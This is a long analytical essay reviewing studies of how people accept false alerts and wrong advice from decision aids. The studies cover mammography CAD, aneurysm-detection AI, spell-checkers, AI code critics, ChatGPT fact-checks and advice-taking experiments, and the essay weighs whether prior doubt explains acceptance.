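If readers accept false prompts mainly because the prompts settle their doubts, they should do so mostly on areas they had already noticed and hesitated over. If the main reason is that prompts draw attention, readers should accept them on inconspicuous areas that they would otherwise have left alone with apparent confidence.

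The forms recorded what readers wrote but not where they looked, so they cannot show why marking rose by 12.3 points. The tool may have drawn readers' attention to areas they would otherwise have missed, or readers may have already noticed and silently dismissed those areas, then recorded them only because the tool had marked them.

Readers' remarks while working are better evidence that prompts settle doubts. *‘Repairing’ the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) reports observations of readers during the tool's clinical trial, including the reader quoted earlier, who would probably have let an unclear case go if there had been no prompt.

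Other readers also said in discussions after the trial that a prompt had led them to recall a case they would have "let go", according to the 2005 paper by Alberdi and colleagues. The observers spent about a month in total with readers, during the trial and everyday screening, and reviewed video of the sessions.

These remarks show that experts sometimes use a prompt to settle a doubt, but not how often. The reader could also see the prompt when she guessed what she would have done without it. The papers that quote her do not report whether the patient had cancer, so the prompt that changed the reader's mind may have been correct.

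### A study in which recalls could only rise

An Italian study appears to show that false prompts have a larger effect on recalls. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that a screening programme in Florence had originally reported as negative. Thirty-one of the women developed cancer within two years and 89 did not. The radiologists read the whole set alone, then again with CAD one or two weeks later.

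Among the women without cancer, recalls rose from 16.9% of readings without computer-aided detection (CAD) to 23.9% with it. CAD had marked 73 of these women's 89 mammograms. Detection of the early cancers also rose, from 32.2% of readings to 42.1%.

The counting method made a rise in recalls almost inevitable. If a radiologist recalled a woman at the first reading, the study automatically counted her as recalled at the second, whatever the radiologist then decided. It also counted new recalls based on marked areas. The researchers chose this rule to match the intended use of CAD, which is meant to add recalls and never to be used to cancel one.

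But such a rule can make ordinary inconsistency look like an effect of the tool. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 healthy women's mammograms twice without any tool and recalls 17 women each time, but only 10 of them are the same women. Counting everyone recalled at either reading gives 24, nearly the figure in the study.

Inconsistency probably explains only part of the actual rise, because a new recall counted only if it was for an area the tool had marked. But the radiologists do appear to have been inconsistent. On the 16 cancers that the tool failed to mark, they reported suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without CAD and only 31 with it. The counting rule excluded all such reversals. In the British trial, too, of the 196 recalls that missed the cancer's location in one reading, only 78 missed it again in the other.

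Ciatto and colleagues also simulated two radiologists reading each mammogram separately, with either able to recall the woman. The recall rate among women without cancer was 26.1%, higher than with CAD. Any second reading will add false recalls if neither reading can cancel a recall made by the other. The seven-point rise with CAD is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the effect of the false prompts.

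Data from more ordinary screening cases are easier to interpret in one respect, because most of the women are healthy and the cases are not chosen to be difficult. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that readers using CAD recalled 40 of 555 normal cases that had a prompt (7%) and 5 of 306 that had none (2%). Some of this gap would probably exist without the tool, since prompted cases may look more suspicious to begin with. The absence of prompts may also have reassured readers about the other cases. Readers passed 93% of the normal cases with false prompts.

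The evidence is mixed on whether CAD increases false recalls overall. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe a study by Fenton and colleagues of more than 200,000 women at 43 screening centres, in which recalls and biopsies rose with CAD but the share of cancers detected did not. They also cite studies in which readers using CAD recalled fewer healthy women. An eye-tracking study from Nottingham, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), found fewer errors with AI on falsely prompted cases.

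### Novices searching for one mass or many

In the laboratory, researchers can make the search harder on purpose and see whether people accept more false prompts. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) did this in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. Novices looked for masses digitally inserted into normal mammograms. The CAD prompt was a red box, which usually surrounded the mass when there was one but also appeared in a random place on about a quarter of the images without a mass.

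In one experiment, participants searched for a single mass whose appearance they knew. In two others, participants searched for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The table shows how often they reported a mass on images that had none.

| Search task | No box | False box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known mass, on 50% of images | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.0 points |
| One known mass, on 2% of images | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0.8 points |
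| Eight possible masses, on 50% of images | 27.4% | 45.6% | 18.2 points |
| Eight possible masses, on 4% of images | 32.2% | 47.0% | 14.8 points |
| Eight possible masses, on 50% of images (new participants) | 6.9% | 11.3% | 4.4 points |

The false box had a clear effect when people did not know exactly what they were looking for, but no statistically reliable effect when they did. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people remember each target less precisely when they have to keep several in mind, so more harmless patches seem to match one of them. That would leave people unsure about more images, and a box could then sway their decision.

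This fits the idea that doubt makes people accept false alerts, but it does not show that people gave the alert more weight when they were unsure. With eight possible masses, the false box multiplied the odds of a false alarm by between 1.7 and 2.2. With one known mass, the figures were 3.6 and 1.4, although false alarms were so rare in that condition that neither number is reliable. The results are consistent with the alert having the same influence in both conditions but changing more decisions when more of them were close.

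The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment in the last row of the table repeated the task from the third row with 24 new people, and the effect was only about a quarter as large. Another group, who searched for the same eight masses but never saw boxes, raised false alarms on 11% to 13% of images. The people in the third and fourth rows may have been unusually ready to report a mass.

Those two rows also help show whether people accepted too many false boxes. When half of the images contained a mass, 160 of the 210 images with a box (76%) contained one, compared with 160 of 1,360 (12%) when masses were rare. A box deserved far less trust when masses were rare, but people accepted false ones about equally often. Participants in the earlier CAD experiment, who saw only statistics, similarly neglected prevalence. Kunar's participants received no feedback, so they had little chance to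 learn how rarely a box was right.

### Certainty and experience in a study of brain aneurysms

None of these mammography studies asked readers how sure they were before a prompt appeared. The British forms recorded how suspicious an area looked, and the reanalysis did not sort false prompts by readers' unaided scores. It measured difficulty by the share of readers who made errors. Ciatto and colleagues recorded which lesions readers would recall, and Kunar and colleagues made the task more ambiguous but did not measure confidence. Hartswood's reader expressed doubt only after she saw the prompt.

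A more recent study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), did record how certain radiologists were. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart, and rated each section of artery from 1 ("certainly not present") to 4 ("certainly present").

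Ten of the scans had a false AI finding, each marking normal anatomy that can resemble an aneurysm: five vessel loops, three funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two small branching arteries. Such structures would probably make a reader hesitate, especially an inexperienced one.

The effect of the false findings depended heavily on experience. Each group in the table had three radiologists, who together gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked sections.

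| Experience | Rated "certainly not present" without AI | Rated "certainly not present" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year or so of neuroradiology | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Only the change in the least experienced group was statistically significant. These readers also recommended follow-up scans more often, and their MRI recommendations for the false findings rose from 9 to 21.

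They may not have believed that most of these findings were aneurysms, since a rating of 2 means "likely not present". Without AI, they rated 11 of the 30 findings above 1 and recommended follow-up for 10. With AI, they rated 23 above 1 and recommended follow-up for 22. The close match between these counts suggests that even a small doubt was enough for them to recommend another scan. They probably acted on well below a 50% chance of an aneurysm, as radiologists do with cancer when they recall women after a mammogram.

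One result from Kim and colleagues counts against the idea that false alerts mainly change judgements that readers were already unsure about. Most of the ratings that rose with AI had been 1 without it, meaning that the readers had been certain there was no aneurysm.

This objection has some force, but across all nine readers, 56 of the 90 ratings without AI (62%) were 1. Most of the increases would therefore start from 1 even if a false finding were equally likely to raise any rating. To show that doubt made no difference, one would have to compare the share of 1s that rose with the share of 2s and 3s that rose.

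A rating of 1 can also mean different things. One reader may have studied a loop in an artery and confidently recognised it as normal, while another may never have noticed it. The scale combined diagnosis and certainty in one number, so it cannot distinguish these two readers. The AI would have drawn the second reader's attention to the loop for the first time, which could explain a jump from certainty to suspicion without any earlier doubt. This could be common among beginners.

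The study's design may also have encouraged the radiologists to accept the AI's marks. Before the first session, the researchers showed them five correct AI findings, partly to build trust in the tool. The researchers then told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. In the usual procedure for CAD in mammography, the reader forms an opinion before seeing the marks, which may offer some protection against accepting false ones.

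The inexperienced radiologists had good reason to follow the tool, since they found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. The more experienced groups already found at least 94% on their own and had little to gain. Under signal detection theory, weaker users should shift their cutoff further after an alert, and the least experienced group may have been doing roughly that.

Other imaging studies, including a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, also suggest that skill offers some protection. In the British trial, readers who were better at telling cancers from harmless tissue were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. But all of the trial's readers were experienced, and on average they still became more suspicious of falsely marked areas. None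 had used CAD before, however, so they had not had years to learn which marks to dismiss.

The lack of change among the neuroradiologists is also limited evidence, since it comes from three people and 30 ratings. Totals can stay equal even when individual ratings change in both directions, and radiologists at work face pressures that are absent from a study. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. A radiologist in that position could act on a false alert while doubting it as much as before.

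## False flags in spelling, code and fact checking

Doubt is hard to measure in medical images because a reader has no opinion of a shadow until they have seen it. Doubt about spelling is easier to measure. A researcher can ask a writer to spell "preventive", and to say how sure they are, a week before a spell-checker underlines the word, so the spell-checker can't have influenced the answer. The main spell-checker experiments used a similar design, but not exactly this one.

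People can know how to spell a word and still overlook a misspelling of it. Gadala's thesis describes a 2004 experiment by Lauren Figueredo and Connie Varnhagen, who had people proofread an essay and then gave them a copy with every error marked. Average spellers had overlooked a third of the errors they later corrected in the marked copy. They may have already known those spellings, or the marks may have helped them guess. A false flag can likewise either draw attention to a correct word or settle a doubt about it, as a false prompt can on a mammogram.

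### One business letter, with and without the checker

The best-known study of false flags in text is the Pittsburgh experiment with "Bales has". Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, asked 33 undergraduates to proofread a one-page business letter, half with Microsoft Word's red and green underlining and half without it. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported the average number of errors.

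| Verbal test scores | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

These totals combine correct phrases that students made wrong with real errors that they left in place. The newspaper gave no breakdown, so the totals don't show that false flags tripled the errors of good writers.

Galletta and colleagues published a larger version in 2005, with 65 students, which did separate the two. Their letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five errors that it missed and five correct phrases that it flagged. Students without the checker read the same letter, so the study can compare the same item with and without the flag, a comparison that most work on false alerts lacks.

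| Type of item | Effect of the checker on stronger students | Effect of the checker on weaker students |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word flagged | Left fewer | Left fewer, with a larger gain |
| Correct phrases that Word flagged | Spoiled more | Spoiled more |
| Errors that Word missed | Left about twice as many | Little change |

False flags caused errors in both groups, but they were only part of the harm. The good writers also lost their advantage over the weaker ones on the errors that Word missed.

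This breakdown doesn't fit the newspaper's figures. With five false flags and five missed errors, the checker could add at most 10 errors to a student's total, yet the stronger students' average rose by 11. Averages of 16 and 17 are also impossible with 15 planted items. The earlier version must have used a different letter or also counted other mistakes.

The published study provides little evidence about doubt, because the researchers used students' scores on a university entrance test, which measures general verbal ability and not how sure a student was about a particular phrase. Without the checker, students with lower and higher scores did about equally well on the five correct phrases, so there is no sign that the lower scorers were less sure of them. With the checker, the lower scorers accepted slightly more false flags, but the difference could have been due to chance.

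At least one of the false flags should have been easy to reject. The sentence before "Bales has proven himself" named Michael Bales as the best candidate, so a reader of both would know that Bales was one man. A student who changed "has" to "have" had either not connected the two sentences or trusted Word's grammar checker over their own judgment. Either could happen to a student who had no doubts about the sentence before Word flagged it. The newspaper did not report how many students made that change.

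Galletta and colleagues attributed the missed errors to laziness or over-reliance among the good writers. Gadala suggests that doubt could explain them instead. A good writer might hesitate over "rolls", see no underline and take that as confirmation, whereas a weaker writer would have missed the error with or without the checker. This is plausible, but it concerns trust in the checker when it flags nothing, and neither study tested it.

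Gadala also describes a smaller experiment that Cristina Gray ran for a master's thesis in 2012. Participants proofread first without a checker, then with a perfect one, and finally with one that both flagged correct words and missed errors. The imperfect checker helped the weaker spellers but made half of the stronger ones perform worse. Using the perfect checker first may have made participants more willing to trust the imperfect one. Gadala's summary does not separate the effects of the false flags from those of the misses.

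### Forty-seven people and 29 false flags

The simulated spell-checker in the opening section comes from an experiment in the last chapter of Gadala's thesis. Each of the 47 participants edited four passages of about 650 words. They had six minutes for each of the two easy passages and nine for each of the two difficult ones. The checker turned suspect words red but suggested no replacements. Participants knew it had a limited vocabulary and would sometimes flag correct words.

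Each person used the checker at two settings, with one easy and one difficult passage per setting. The more sensitive setting placed 21 false flags across its two passages and the more specific one placed 8, so each person saw 29 in all.

In their 2021 report on the experiment, Gadala and colleagues say that participants changed about 7.5 correct words per person into misspellings. If all of those words were flagged, participants misspelled about 26% of the falsely flagged words. The real share is lower if they also misspelled some unflagged words, as they probably did.

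Acceptance could still be higher than 26%, because this count leaves out changes such as "preventive" to "preventative". Gadala noticed many such changes, but a lot of them were switches between "s" and "z" in words like "organize", which were more common in some passages than in others, so she limited the thesis's analysis to misspellings.

The best evidence that the flags caused some of these errors is that the same people changed more correct words to incorrect ones under the setting with more false flags, in both the easy passages (p = 0.032) and the difficult ones (p = 0.003). The study had no condition without a checker. Gadala considered adding an unmarked passage but decided against it because it would have given participants more work and, if badly matched, could have distorted the results.

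One setting produced more than twice as many false flags as the other, but participants did not report finding it significantly more annoying or less reliable. About two-thirds could tell which setting made more errors of a given kind, compared with the half expected from guessing. Participants may have dismissed most false flags too quickly to be bothered by them, or never realised that many of the flags were false.

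### What the thesis assumed about doubt

Gadala inferred how sure participants were of each word from the type of word and their spelling ability, rather than asking them. The words came from a 1985 study by F. William Fischer and colleagues, which sorted them into three levels: words spelled roughly as they sound ("retort"), words that depend on a spelling rule ("thinned") and words with rare patterns ("bourgeois"). Gadala expected good spellers to be unsure mainly of the hardest words, and poor spellers to be unsure of easier words and not to know the hardest ones.

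She then described how a writer in each state of knowledge would react to a correctly spelled word. The percentages are her rough guesses, made to compare the sizes of the effects.

| What the writer thinks of a correct word | Chance of changing it without a flag | Chance of changing it with a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the spelling | About 0% | About 0% |
| Is unsure of the spelling | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
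| Does not know the spelling | About 0% | About 50% |

Gadala assumes in the model that a writer who knows a word will not change it because of a flag, so the model can't be used as evidence that false flags don't lead people to change words they are sure of.

False flags can also mislead writers who had no doubts beforehand. A writer who doesn't know a word leaves it alone, perhaps without hesitation, until the flag appears and then guesses. The flag raises this writer's chance of an error by about 50 percentage points, as it does for an unsure writer. Gadala expected even more harm where an unsure writer would otherwise have read past the word without noticing it, because the chance of a change without the flag is near zero.

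If the model is right, good spellers should have accepted fewer false flags, because they know more words. To test this, Gadala measured spelling ability with the thirty-word dictation that participants took after the editing.

| Group, by dictation score | Misspellings left uncorrected (of 60) | Correct words spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Better spellers | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| Weaker spellers | 36.4 | 7.6 |

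The better spellers corrected about 13 more misspellings than the weaker spellers but spoiled almost exactly the same number of correct words. The way errors were counted does not explain this, because better spellers who wrongly changed a word were probably more likely to produce another real word, which would not have been counted as an error.

Gadala offers two explanations, both conjectural. The false flags may have fallen on words that even good spellers were unsure about, or good spellers may have come to trust the checker because it caught difficult mistakes. The first explanation fits the design, since she deliberately put many of the false flags on harder words, but the data don't show that the good spellers doubted the particular correct spellings they changed.

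The dictation was also an imprecise test. Some participants misheard the recordings, and Gadala accepted any valid spelling of what they seemed to have heard, so "Japanese" counted as correct for "jeopardy" and "wonderful" for "rendezvous". This probably made the groups less distinct, although the scores still predicted quite well who would correct real misspellings.

The result changed when she instead grouped people by how well they had edited the passages. The better editors spoiled significantly fewer correct words, an average of 6.0 compared with 8.7 for the weaker ones. But this comparison is partly circular, because spoiled words were among the errors that determined who counted as a better editor. It shows that some people were consistently worse on both kinds of error, but not that knowledge protects people from false flags.

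In the difficult passages, the extra false flags from the sensitive setting appeared to hurt the better spellers more than the weaker ones. Gadala suggests that the better spellers were unsure of these words and accepted the flags, while the weaker spellers did not know the words and left them unchanged. Her model does not predict this difference, because in the table of guesses above, a flag adds about 50 points in both cases.

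### The test that the data would allow

Only two of the dictation's thirty words, "clannish" and "plagiarism", appear in the thesis's list of target words for the passages. Gadala therefore knew how well each person spelled in general, but not whether they could spell a word the checker had wrongly flagged.

The experiment's data still allow a better test of false flags than the thesis reports. Each passage appeared under the sensitive setting for some participants and under the specific setting for others. The sensitive setting falsely flagged every word that the specific setting did, plus six more in each easy passage and seven more in each difficult one. In total, 26 correct words were flagged for some participants but not for others.

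With 47 participants, those words provide about 1,200 decisions. For each word, one could subtract the share of people who changed it without a flag from the share who changed it with one, then check whether the difference was larger for harder words. The thesis groups all the correct words that people made wrong, whether flagged or not, and lists separating them as future work. It also proposes comparing each person's errors on words at each level with their dictation score at that level.

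This analysis would still measure difficulty and not doubt. Measuring doubt would take a confidence rating for each word, given in advance.

### When readers said they were unsure

For mammograms, the thesis does use people's own statements of doubt. In an appendix, Gadala returns to the British CAD trial, where readers had four options: recall the woman, discuss the case but probably recall her, discuss it but probably not recall her, or not recall her. Gadala treated the two middle answers, which made up 16% of opinions, as unsure.

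Unsure opinions were nearly five times as likely as sure ones to change after the reader saw the tool's output, and 46.5% of unsure opinions were initially wrong. Sure opinions were nearly five times as likely to be correct. This must be a ratio of odds, because 53.5% of unsure opinions were correct and five times that exceeds 100%. Readers working alone were wrong on about 20% of all cases, which implies an error rate of roughly 15% on the cases they felt sure about.

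This is direct evidence that doubtful judgements are less stable, but weaker evidence that prompts change them. A reader who would "probably" recall a woman has to shift only one step along the scale to reverse the decision, whereas a reader who is sure must shift two. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings would therefore reverse more of the unsure opinions even if the tool had shown nothing.

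Gadala also gives one figure for all changes, which includes readers who rightly changed their minds after a correct prompt and readers who dropped a suspicion because there was no prompt. To show that false prompts do more damage to doubtful opinions, one would have to count the readers who moved from "probably not recall" to recall on normal cases with false prompts, and compare them with readers who made the same move when they reread the case without prompts.

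The thesis's glaucoma experiment also looked at clinicians' uncertainty, but its risk calculator gave a percentage rather than a verdict, so there was no false alert to accept. Clinicians who knew that advice was coming set a higher threshold for treatment in their first answer, which is another reason to collect confidence ratings well before any flag appears.

### Experts who kept wrong labels

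Specialists accept some false flags too. In a study reported in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled concepts in text while software suggested labels they could keep or reject. A wrong suggestion is close to a false flag because it marks text as something it is not.

The vast majority of the experts accepted between 10% and 20% of the incorrect suggestions, but one accepted only 8% and another 58%. Skill did not explain these extremes. The expert who accepted the fewest was below average at finding the concepts in an earlier stage of the study, and the one who accepted the most had above-average accuracy. Similarly, better spellers in Gadala's dictation study were no better at rejecting false flags.

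In a version of the task where 32 suggestions marked the wrong span of text, participants kept an average of 33% of them. The most careful participant kept 16%, and had earlier been less accurate than average.

These acceptance rates don't show how many of the same mistakes the experts would have made without the suggestions, so the software may not have caused all of the 10% to 20%. The unaided rate is probably low for many wrong labels, because a person who starts with unmarked text has to think of the wrong label themselves.

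According to the study, many of the mistakes looked like snap judgements based on the name of the suggested concept, rather than the result of doubt. An expert who sees a familiar name beside a plausible phrase may approve it without considering whether it is right. Participants also misjudged the software's accuracy. One thought that 95% of its labels were correct, despite having accepted only about 80% of them.

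### Bugs that do not exist

False flags from language models can be more persuasive because they come with explanations. A spell-checker only underlines a word in red, leaving the writer to work out what might be wrong, but a model reviewing code can describe a non-existent bug in a fluent paragraph.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. They warn that the bugs it invents could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People who wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

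The reviewers must therefore have rejected some of the false reports. But this does not give an acceptance rate, which would require a control group who judged the same correct code without the false report. It would also help to know which lines had worried the reviewers before they read the critique, because a programmer who already distrusts a loop may find an invented explanation of why it fails very convincing.

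### True headlines that a model calls false

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed political headlines to more than 2,000 people and compared those who saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline with a control group who did not. Here an alert is a verdict of "false", and a person accepts a false alert by disbelieving a true headline that they would have believed without the verdict.

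The study used a version of ChatGPT that is now very old. It called 90% of the false headlines false, but it also called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about most of the other true ones. Seeing its verdicts lowered belief in the true headlines it called false by about 13 percentage points compared with the control group.

This was a modest reaction by the odds rule. A verdict of "false" was 4.5 times as common on false headlines as on true ones. A reader who thought a headline was 60% likely to be true should have lowered that to 25% after such a verdict, and stopped believing it. If many readers were in that position, belief should have fallen by much more than 13 points. However, the participants did not know how accurate the model was, and some may have recognised the headlines from the news.

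The experiment did not record what each person thought of a headline before seeing the verdict. The control group's answers show which headlines people found hard to judge, but only four of the twenty true headlines received a false verdict. That is too few to show whether false verdicts reduced belief more for the harder headlines.

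## Confidence before advice and the acceptance of wrong advice

In experiments on advice-taking, participants answer a question and rate how sure they are before seeing an adviser's or an AI's answer. They can then change their own answer. The headline experiment did not record what people thought before they saw any advice.

A researcher can then sort the results by whether the first answer was right and whether the advice was right. For false alerts, the most important cases are those in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Suppose there are 100 such cases, and people were unsure in 40 and sure in 60. If they switch to the wrong answer in 24 of the 40 unsure cases (60%) but only 12 of the 60 sure cases (20%), doubt has made them easier to mislead. Few studies report this comparison, although several collect the data for it.

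### An AI's answers to visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 master's students puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. They earned money for each puzzle they got right, and they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

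The AI's answer differed from the student's first answer on 206 trials. Students at the lowest confidence level adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% at the highest level. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of adopting it by about 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

The two percentages combine responses to right and wrong advice. Unsure students were probably wrong more often, so the AI was more likely to be right when it contradicted them, and people may accept a right answer more easily once they see it. The odds ratio adjusts for whether the AI and the student were right, and it is very close to the unadjusted ratio calculated from the two percentages, about 0.59 per point. Differences in the quality of the advice therefore don't seem to explain the pattern. However, the adjustment assumes that confidence has the same effect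 on responses to right and wrong advice, and Cohen and colleagues did not report testing this.

The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on 98 of the 206 trials, and that students answered 33 of those 98 correctly after seeing its prediction. If the reported starting accuracy of 37% applies to the same trials, about 76 first answers were right. The AI must have been wrong on all 76, because its prediction differed from the student's first answer. By this rough estimate, wrong advice overturned 43 of the 76 right answers (57%). Students adopted correct advice somewhat more often, on 70 of 108 trials (65%).

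The relevant comparison would divide those 76 answers among five levels of confidence. Others could attempt it because the researchers have published each participant's data, but with only about 15 answers at each level, the result would be imprecise. The researchers also decided to analyse confidence only after collecting the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. Some of the effect may also come from differences between people. A student who lacks confidence in general might give low ratings and defer to the AI on every puzzle, whether or not that puzzle was doubtful.

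### Right answers about skin lesions

A task with only two possible answers is easier to analyse, because whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge whether each of 15 skin lesions was cancer. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. The AI was right about 12 of the lesions.

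Participants disagreed with the AI on 375 of 750 occasions and switched to its answer on 200 of those 375. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 4%, so a person who was 25 points less sure had nearly three times the odds of switching. The analysis accounted for differences in how readily participants switched, so the result is less likely to reflect only a few timid people.

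Wrong advice overturned 46 of 86 right answers, or 53%. Right advice corrected 154 of 289 wrong answers, which is also 53%. As a group, then, participants were no better at resisting bad advice than good advice. (The paper's discussion section gives 73% for switches to wrong advice, but the 53% from its detailed counts fits the participants' final accuracy.)

Cao and colleagues did not report whether the 46 overturned answers were the less confident ones. That result would be weak evidence about false alerts anyway, because the 86 right answers concerned only three images. Half of them (43) were about a cancer that the AI called harmless, which is a missed target. Another 37 were about one harmless mole that the AI called cancer.

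The odds of switching answers were about 2.5 times as high for participants who had first said "harmless" as for those who had first said "cancer", so a warning was more persuasive than a reassurance.

Specialists also give up right answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), 12 dermatologists each judged 100 images, half of them melanomas, and then judged them again with an AI's verdict. When the AI disagreed with them, they abandoned 39% of their right answers and corrected 46% of their wrong ones. A rough calculation from the published accuracy figures suggests that they found warnings more persuasive, switching about half the time when the AI proposed melanoma but only about a third of the time when it proposed a harmless mole.

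When the AI contradicted the dermatologists, their initial confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It averaged 63.2% when they were right and 60.8% when they were wrong. A dermatologist who deferred to the AI only when unsure would have given up almost as large a share of right answers as of wrong ones.

### A good policy that still accepts errors

Taking advice when unsure is often sensible, because people are usually more likely to be wrong when they feel unsure. Suppose someone answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and feels sure about half of them. They get 95% of that half right and 60% of the other half. An adviser gets 80% of each half right, and its errors are unrelated to the person's.

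| | Sure (500 questions) | Unsure (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that meet wrong advice | 95 | 60 |
| Wrong first answers that meet right advice | 20 | 160 |
| Best response to a disagreement | Keep the first answer | Take the advice |
| Right answers lost under this policy | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong answers corrected under this policy | 0 | 160 |

This policy leaves the person with 125 errors, compared with 225 if they ignored the adviser and 200 if they always followed it. They still accept wrong advice on 60 questions that they had answered correctly but were unsure about. An experimenter would find that wrong advice overturned 100% of the correct answers they were unsure about and none of those they were confident in. This is the largest difference possible, even though the person is making the best use of the advice.

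The fall from 81.8% to 35.9% in the puzzle study is therefore not evidence that unsure students trusted the AI too much. Showing that would require knowing how often students were right at each level of confidence. Across all 206 disagreements, the AI was right more often than the students' first answers (52% against about 37%). If students had followed it every time, they would have given 108 right answers, slightly more than the 103 they gave after seeing its predictions.

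Clinicians followed a similar policy in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026). They disagreed with an AI on 499 of 1,300 image assessments and accepted its diagnosis in 395 of those cases. Of the diagnoses they accepted, 16 were wrong. They also rejected at least 33 wrong ones, so they accepted at most a third of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own.

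Across the study, 46 diagnoses that were right at first became wrong after the clinicians saw the AI's output. Wrong advice can't explain 33 of these changes, because the AI's diagnosis had matched the clinician's correct first one. Similarly, in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), some doctors changed a correct decision to an incorrect one despite a correct AI suggestion. This is the "second look" problem again, and without a comparison group that answers twice with no advice, researchers may attribute some second-look changes to wrong advice.

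The policy in the table works only because the person's confidence tracks their accuracy, but the dermatologists' confidence barely did so when the AI contradicted them. The policy also depends on the adviser staying reliable when the person is unsure, and the CAD tool in the British trial was much less reliable on the cancers that readers found hard.

### Advice on hard and easy tasks

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before AI systems existed to give it. They usually ask people to estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, then show them an adviser's estimate and measure how far they move towards it. Someone who guesses 100 km, hears 200 km and settles on 130 km has given the advice a weight of 30%. The average weight in such experiments is about 30%, though a weight of 50% would generally be more accurate if the adviser knows as much as the person.

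In 2007 Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported that people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to ask for it. If true, this would be good evidence that people accept advice too readily when they are unsure.

There is now good reason to doubt the finding. Many Co-Authors' page on *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* records who handled the paper's data. Moore says there that he never had access to the raw data, and that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed it. He also reports that a replication failed to confirm the results, and says he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

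Other studies support the weaker claim that people use advice more when a task is harder. Wang and Du found in 2018 that people gave advice more weight when judging images that the researchers had blurred. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment with trivia questions in which people took less advice on easy questions than their advisers wanted them to.

But people who rely more on advice for hard tasks aren't necessarily relying on it too much. If blurring an image makes a person less accurate but doesn't affect the adviser's accuracy, the person is right to give the advice more weight.

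An early large study of AI advice found a similar but small effect of difficulty. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then saw a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers 23% of the time, and about three percentage points more often on harder images than on easier ones. The harder images always came second, so tiredness or familiarity with the task could also explain this difference.

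Participants who got none of five practice aircraft right changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn treated the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants learned after each practice round whether they were right. But the average score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so a high score may have come more from luck than skill, though it could still have made someone feel confident. The score also doesn't measure how sure a participant was about any particular aircraft, so the study compares confident and unconfident people rather than clear and doubtful items.

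The medical literature has the same gap. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that analysed right and wrong AI advice separately. It reports that people with higher self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice, but cites only one study for this.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require participants to answer even when they have no idea. In a July 2026 study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro let participants decline to answer. They asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

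In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. In another experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although people with AI answered only 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without.

The last experiment is the most relevant to alerts because the advice appeared automatically. For half of the participants, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining did neither.

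| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice, no payment for accuracy | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, paid for accuracy | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice, paid for accuracy | 7% | 14% | 79% |

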